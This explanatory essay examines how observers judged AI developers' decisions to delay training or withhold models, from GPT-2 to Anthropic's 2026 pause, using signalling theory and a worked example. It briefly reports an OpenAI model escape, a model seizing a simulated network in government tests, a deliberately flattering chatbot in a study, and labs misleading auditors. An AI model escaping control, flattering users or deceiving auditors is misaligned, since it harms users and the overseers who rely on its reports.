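A reader called Archimedes, commenting on the LessWrong post StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether the delay was "safety-washing". Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and spent the next weeks on their later training stages anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out, because they don't know Anthropic's original schedule. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably reveal a fake delay. According to Johnson, Anthropic had also given METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture "employee-like access", so people outside the company may be able to tell whether training has started.

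Anthropic's transfer of staff would be harder to fake. Nolan reports that it had moved dozens of technical employees from the teams that train and run its models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. The transfer takes skilled people away from the work that keeps Anthropic competitive, and the employees know whether it has happened. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, in *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026), judged the training delay expensive for a company that had gone public less than two weeks earlier. It also reported Anthropic's statement that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems.

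Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading after the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited in Parekh (2026), *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. They had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before. Investors may have thought the delay too short to matter, or liked a company that looked responsible. They may also have been reacting to unconfirmed rumours that weekend, mentioned by Nolan, of an Anthropic breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. One morning's trading isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. But if investors do reward restraint, Anthropic's next delay will be weaker evidence of its motives.

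Many safety researchers thought the measures were sincere but too small, or so small that their sincerity didn't matter. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving through fog at 90 kilometres an hour near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September proposal to slowing to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he wrote that he should have said 85 (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but objected that it was still racing towards superintelligence and drawing others into the race.

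Some of this distrust predated the essay. Nolan reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. In September, Karpf (2026) remarked in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was worried about AI but not enough to delay the share sale. Karpf argued that outside monitors of AI companies, unlike banking regulators, are not backed by government penalties. His objection also applies to the November measures, since Anthropic sets the standard for ending the training delay and faces no penalty for ending it early.

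RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If a company thinks things would go well about 80 percent of the time if it builds superintelligence quickly, but only 60 percent of the time if a rival does, stopping alone would make a bad outcome more likely. The argument is valid if the company has the odds right, but any leading developer can believe that its own odds are the better ones. A developer that reasons this way would accept only short delays until its competitors had to wait too.

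### Whether rivals followed

Amodei hoped they would, as his idea of a "race to the top" requires. He wrote that companies usually become more interested in a practice when recruits who turned them down say it attracted them to Anthropic.

Rival executives quickly agreed with him in general terms. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, recounts that Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the September essay within days and that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, did so more cautiously. He also reports that the White House pushed back. By 18 November, Altman was saying publicly that he didn't know whether Anthropic's approach was safe (Katz, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*).

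Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence can exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety measures improved. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, compared the news to a headline from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, since Altman runs one of the companies setting the pace. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a more specific limit. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, thought this would help but that developers could get round it. For instance, a model trained without the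 letter Z could be extremely capable but bad at predicting ordinary text, so it would look weaker than it was.

OpenAI was proposing that all developers accept limits together, and press coverage in the first days of December mentioned no rival that had adopted a training delay or a 14-day wait in response to Anthropic. OpenAI had paused its own frontier training three months before Anthropic did, but because of an escape, not as a precaution. In July, 1,386 employees of these companies had written in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that every company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

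## What decided how each act was read

In a simple hypothetical case, two developers each have a finished model. One is cautious and the other only wants attention. The audience can't tell them apart, so it gives each a 50 percent chance of being the cautious one. Being seen as cautious is worth 4 units to either developer if the audience is certain, and proportionately less if it isn't, so a 50 percent belief is worth 2. Withholding the model also avoids some harm, which is worth 6 units to the cautious developer and nothing to the attention seeker. Whether each developer withholds its model depends on how much a developer loses by withholding.

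| Cost of withholding | Cautious developer's gain from it | Attention seeker's gain from it | Audience's belief in a developer that withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + 2 − 1 = 7, so it withholds | 0 + 2 − 1 = 1, so it withholds | Stays at 50% |
| 7 | 6 + 4 − 7 = 3, so it withholds | 0 + 4 − 7 = −3, so it releases | Rises to 100% |
| 12 | 6 + 4 − 12 = −2, so it releases | 0 + 4 − 12 = −8, so it releases | Nobody withholds |

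When withholding has a cost of 1, both developers withhold, so the audience learns nothing from it. At a cost of 7, the benefit to reputation is smaller than the cost, so only the cautious developer, which also cares about the harm, withholds. At 12, even the cautious developer releases its model, so the audience would be wrong to read release as carelessness.

When the cost is between 2 and 4, some attention seekers withhold and others don't. At a cost of 3, an attention seeker would gain by withholding if no others did, but would lose if they all did. The balance comes when a third of them withhold, because the audience's belief is then 75 percent, which makes the reputation worth exactly 3.

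The cost here is net of any gains from withholding. If withholding a model lost 7 units of sales but the dramatic refusal attracted new investors and customers worth 6, the net cost would be only 1, and attention seekers would withhold again.

Some companies would even gain by withholding a model, because releasing it would draw customers away from a product they already sell and lose them money overall. Such a company would withhold the model even if it cared nothing about harm and got no credit for caution, so its decision is not evidence of caution. Google was in roughly this position if its chatbots threatened its search advertising, and an audience that merely suspects this motive will stop giving credit.

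### The cases compared

Real audiences have to guess at these costs, and often at the danger too. The table compares what they could find out at the time or later. The time until a rival matched each model is measured from the model's announcement, or from roughly the end of training for the first Claude and GPT-4.

| Hold | Revenue forgone | Announced? | Outside checks | Rival matched it after | Condition for release | Later conduct | Common reading |
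|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None | Yes, at length | Four research partners | 6 months | None | Full release after 9 months | Hype |
| LaMDA | Unknown, large in hindsight | Barely | Small public trial | 18 months | None | Bard, with similar faults | Positioning, or a mistake |
| DALL-E 2 | A few months' sales | Yes | About 200 early users | 3 to 4 months | None | Open to all within 6 months | Caution, then slowness |
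| Imagen | Unknown | Briefly | None | 3 months | Unnamed safeguards | Public version in 2024 | Caution |
| Voicebox, VALL-E 2 | Little | Briefly | None | Similar tools already on sale | VALL-E 2: consent check and detector | No release | Caution |
| Voice Engine | Sales of a priced feature | Yes, at length | About 10 testers | Similar tools already on sale | Consent check, barred voices | Approved customers only | Caution, some hype |
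| First Claude | Unclear then, perhaps billions | No | None | 3 to 7 months | None public | On sale after ChatGPT | Caution |
| GPT-4 | Up to 7 months' sales | No | Over 50 experts | About 19 months | None public | Design still secret | Positioning |
| gpt-oss | Almost none | Yes | Three reviewers | Already matched | More safety tests | Weights out after 25 days | Caution or positioning |
| Mythos Preview | Probably large | Yes, at length | Government testers, software makers | 5 weeks or several months, depending on the version | Strong enough safeguards | Guarded version after 2 months | All three |
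| GPT-6.1 Astra | Some weeks' sales | After a newspaper report | None published | Unknown | Passing OpenAI's tests | Replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra | Caution |
| Anthropic's release pause, 2026 | Some delayed launches | Yes | Three groups with staff-like access | Too early to say | Better misuse classifiers | Too early to say | Sincere but small |

People usually accepted caution as the motive when they could judge the danger for themselves, as with voice cloning, or when the reason for waiting also seemed to explain the later release, as with the first Claude. They tended to suspect hype when a developer wrote at length about a danger that outsiders couldn't check. They tended to suspect competitive positioning when holding back a model protected an existing business, or when the developer stopped holding it back as soon as a rival acted.

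Developers that said little about holding back a model were rarely accused of hype, but later accounts also left them out. Scientific American called the Mythos decision the first of its kind by a major developer since GPT-2, omitting Imagen, Voicebox, VALL-E 2 and Voice Engine. People who ask whether such warnings usually come true are mainly comparing the most publicized cases.

### Cost

Readers did not always give developers more credit for giving up more to hold back a model. Google lost a lead in chatbots and two of its best researchers and got almost no credit for restraint, while Meta gave up little by withholding Voicebox and readers mostly believed it. The first Claude does fit the pattern the worked example suggests, in which readers should believe a developer that gives up a lot but not one that gives up little.

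Google and Anthropic gave up much the same opportunity to release an early chatbot, whose value hardly anyone foresaw. People later saw Anthropic's loss as a sacrifice and Google's as a blunder, largely because Anthropic's stated reason for waiting no longer applied by the time it launched its chatbot, while Google's still did. So the size of the loss alone didn't decide how people judged each company. They also judged with hindsight, based on what each company lost by waiting rather than what it had expected to lose.

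### Do warnings sell products?

The hype reading assumes that developers benefit from calling a model dangerous. Marketing research offers some support. The Association for Psychological Science's *Warning of Potential Side Effects of a Product Can Increase Its Sales* describes experiments by Carmon and colleagues, who showed people advertisements with or without health warnings. The warnings reduced purchases when people could buy at once, but increased them when people had to wait. In the sweetener experiment, women who had seen the warning ordered 94 percent fewer packets than women who hadn't if they ordered straight away, but 265 percent more if they ordered two weeks later.

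INSEAD Knowledge's *Warnings About Risky Side-Effects Can Boost Sales* gives the researchers' explanation that people think less about details when something is further off, so the side effect matters less to them and the warning seems honest. People also rated risky drugs as more trustworthy when told the drugs weren't on sale yet.

That is uncomfortably close to warning about a model in April and selling a version of it in June. But smokers risk their own health, while hackers harm other people, and a buyer may not care much about those people either way. The experiments also measured how shoppers reacted, whereas a developer that withholds a model has to impress investors, recruits and officials.

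Exclusivity may also help. In Fortune (2026), researchers report that telling people a product isn't for everyone makes the intended customers think it is more specialised and suits them better. This might apply to the companies that Anthropic admitted to Mythos Preview, though the messages in that research were about customers' tastes, not danger.

Other research finds that warnings about AI put people off. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot built to flatter them. Labels disclosing the flattery slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their wish to use it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. This resembles the immediate purchases in the sweetener experiment, because people were using the chatbot on the spot. The researcher Gursoy told Fortune (2024) that many consumers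 are wary of AI because they feel it threatens human identity. If so, a developer that stresses its model's power may lose ordinary customers while impressing investors.

There is less direct evidence about investors. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) says that talk of AI threatening human survival can help companies by making their products seem powerful, encouraging investment, giving executives influence over regulation and drawing attention away from copyright and surveillance. These benefits are plausible, but listing them doesn't show that the talk caused them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes this objection about influence, arguing that technology executives are prominent in policy debates probably because they already had power and money.

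Critics can also spread the claims they object to. In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw quotes Lee Vinsel, who coined "criti-hype" for critical writing that feeds on hype and inflates it. The 2019 articles that raised concerns about GPT-2 repeated OpenAI's warning in starker terms. This brought OpenAI attention even from its critics, which offsets some of what a developer gives up by publicly withholding a model.

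The research makes it plausible that a developer can benefit from warning about a model and then delaying it, but nobody seems to have measured whether that happened with any of these models. The attention can also hurt the developer if it alarms officials, as may have happened to Anthropic in June.

### Outside checks

*Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) defines AI hype as claims about performance or ability without empirical or rigorous theoretical support. It calls for results that are reproducible, precisely described and valid outside the original experiment. By that standard, many of Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview were hype on the first day and less so once Mozilla had listed its fixes. Sam Altman's phrase "fear-based marketing" is a complaint about motive instead.

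Outside checks mostly answer complaints about a lack of evidence. After the government tests and Mozilla's report, informed critics of Mythos Preview argued about how far ahead it was, and few claimed that it couldn't hack. But having three outside reviewers for gpt-oss didn't stop people from suspecting that OpenAI was really reacting to Kimi K2. And many people credited Anthropic with caution over the first Claude, although no outsider had tested it, because of what ChatGPT did to the industry and because they already trusted Anthropic.

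An outside check can also weaken the case for holding back a model. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, cited the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) to argue that a model on general sale had matched the one Anthropic was withholding, five weeks after the announcement. He also pointed to a smaller, cheaper model that did as well with more help from its user. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which took over the institute's simulated company network in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5. Early results can mislead in either direction, so a developer that wants outside checks to count has to keep allowing them.

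Rivals' models also made DALL-E 2's waiting list look pointless. Similar tools were on sale before Voicebox and Voice Engine too, but criminals and pranksters had already used them, which helped people see the decisions to hold back those two models as caution.

### Harm that nobody sees

GPT-2 became the standard example of a false alarm because people downloaded the full model and nothing obvious happened. Decisions to hold back voice generators were taken more seriously because the fake Biden call had already happened. Judging warnings by visible harm seems sensible, but it is unfair to holds that work, because they prevent the harm that would have justified them.

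Suppose people think a model is as likely to be dangerous as harmless. Suppose also that a dangerous model would cause visible harm 70 percent of the time if released openly but 5 percent of the time if its developer withheld it, and that a harmless model never would. If the developer releases the model and no harm appears, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 50 percent to 23 percent. If the developer withholds it and no harm appears, the chance falls only to 49 percent. The absence of visible harm while a model is withheld is therefore almost no evidence about whether withholding it was necessary, and it doesn't show that withholding it worked.

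People learned more about GPT-2 after OpenAI lifted its restriction in November 2019 than in the nine months before. Even after a release, some harm can go unnoticed. Weiss's false comments showed that even the smallest GPT-2 could flood a public consultation, but this did little to change the model's reputation. Anthropic never put Mythos Preview itself on open sale, so nobody will see what happens when anyone can use it. The nearest substitutes are what people do with similar models and what testers can do in controlled conditions, as when OpenAI trained gpt-oss for misuse.

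Anthropic's caution with the first Claude looked wise because the harm the company had feared did happen. This makes the decision look slightly better than it was, since a rumour about Claude had helped cause the harm.

### Headlines, interested speakers and later conduct

The phrase "too dangerous to release" shaped how people remember GPT-2 and gave its critics something to mock. Headline writers used almost the same words about Imagen and Voicebox, but nobody mocked Google or Meta much. The headline seems to have fixed what people remembered OpenAI claiming, while their opinion of the claim depended on whether they found the danger plausible. By the time the first Claude made headlines, the story was already about restraint.

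Many of the people who judged decisions to hold back models had something to gain. Altman was attacking a competitor when he complained about Mythos Preview. Axios reported in June that OpenAI gave unrestricted access to its own hacking-capable models only to vetted researchers, governments and corporate partners. That limits what OpenAI can sell, so it is better evidence of the company's view of the danger than his remark. But what a speaker has tested matters more than whom they work for. Helen Toner praised Anthropic's delay while on OpenAI's board, against her own organisation's interest, and she may still have trusted Anthropic's account too much. The founder of curl had no competing model to sell, but he called the hype marketing on the evidence of one program.

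What developers did later made their earlier explanations much less credible. Google's claim that it had waited for safety reasons became harder to believe when it released Bard without fixing its faults. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with their resources), criticizes Anthropic for letting people think it would stay behind its rivals and for lobbying against strong regulation. It concludes that people should treat Anthropic more like an ordinary AI company.

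Later good conduct affects how people read a hold less than bad conduct does, because continuing to withhold something isn't news. OpenAI, for example, still restricted voice cloning in late 2026. Later conduct is also better evidence about a company's next hold than about its last one. In 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause. That is good evidence about whether to rely on its next promise, but weak evidence about what its founders wanted in the summer of 2022.

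### Why the same act means less each time

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, treats anything a developer visibly does as a possible signal of whether its work benefits society. The signal's meaning depends on who receives it and what they believe about the developer. For example, OpenAI staff in November 2022 took Anthropic's unreleased chatbot, the first Claude, as a sign that a rival might be about to launch, while readers of Anthropic's strategy a few months later saw the decision to hold it back as restraint.

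Rosenstock also explains that a signal becomes unreliable when people reward it, because others learn to produce it without the quality it stood for. The standard example is a colonial bounty on dead cobras, which encouraged people to breed cobras. Withholding a model has become more rewarding since 2019, because a reputation for caution now helps Anthropic recruit and raise money. In the worked example, suppose the reputation is worth up to 16 units instead of 4. If observers think a developer is 50 percent likely to be cautious, its reputation is worth 8 units. An attention seeker then gains by withholding a model even after losing 7 units by doing so, which means that withholding no longer shows a developer is cautious.

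Rosenstock does not think this makes all such signals useless. Some are hard to fake, as when a gazelle leaps high in front of a predator and shows that it would be hard to catch. A statement of ethical principles is easier to fake, like the bright colours of poisonous frogs, which harmless frogs can copy. Rosenstock adds that a company can mislead people without lying, by publishing only the tests it did well on, and that outsiders shouldn't assume the company meant to mislead them.

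### How to make a hold informative

Outsiders can't observe intentions, so a developer will get further by making its conduct checkable than by explaining its motives. Brundage's *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* says outsiders would need high confidence that the developer won't cause a catastrophe by accident, enable others to cause one, or let anyone steal its technology. They would also need high confidence that what it says about its risk tests and how people use its systems is complete and accurate, that it isn't planning harm, and that if this changed, there would be visible signs early enough to act on. Brundage wrote shortly before the 2024 US election that no testing before release had come near this standard.

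Completeness is hard to achieve here. METR could confirm what it saw of gpt-oss, but OpenAI did not disclose its thresholds for dangerous biology. Brundage proposes neutral auditors who vouch for a claim without publishing the evidence behind it, which would protect trade secrets. He notes that inspectors already check nuclear sites and chemical factories on similar terms. He also wants to reward people who report false claims, as the US financial regulator does for tips about fraud. One of his examples is a laboratory that deceives its auditors about which model they are testing. Such rewards would strengthen the argument that some employee would reveal a fake delay.

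A developer could combine these ideas with a condition that it sets in advance. Anthropic stated a condition for Mythos-class models, then decided for itself that it had met the condition. An outside tester could make that decision instead. If the exact thresholds would help attackers, the developer could publish a hash of them on the day it announces the hold, as Anthropic did with its reports of software flaws, and publish the thresholds later. Readers could then check that the developer hadn't changed the thresholds.

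A company could also put money behind a promise not to sell a model until its safeguards pass a test. It would deposit assets with a third party and forfeit them if it broke the promise, an arrangement Patell and Guest propose for governments that promise restraint. This wouldn't prove that the company cares about safety, because a company seeking attention would also wait, and get its deposit back, if it lost little by waiting. But it would make the promise more believable, and people who want protection from a model may care more about that than about motive. A third party could also make smaller commitments more believable. Ben Thompson pointed out in Stratechery that when Anthropic promised not to train on the data it kept from Fable 5 users, it could have stored the data with a third party and did not.

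The gains from publicity are harder to give up, but a developer can reduce them. It could brief independent testers before reporters, which OpenAI did not do with GPT-2, and let the testers describe what the model can do. It could also say in advance what harm it expects when other companies release similar models, and it should admit the forecast was wrong if those models cause none. Nobody can count the attacks that holding back a model prevented, so checking such a forecast is the best available way to judge whether the danger was real.

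Rivals also interpret a developer's decision to hold back a model. Brundage argues that companies find it easier to be cautious when they know that others are being careful. When OpenAI heard the rumour about the first Claude, an auditor whom both companies trusted could have told OpenAI that Anthropic had no launch planned, without showing the whole industry what Anthropic had built. Altman might have launched anyway, but he would have had one less reason to hurry.

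Some claims would remain hard to verify whatever a developer did. Patell and Guest note that it is especially difficult to prove a negative, such as that a country has no secret powerful AI system. A company's claim that it isn't using a withheld model to build the next one is also a negative. To check it, auditors would need access to the model and the company's internal computing records for as long as the hold lasted, since the company could start using the model after an inspection.
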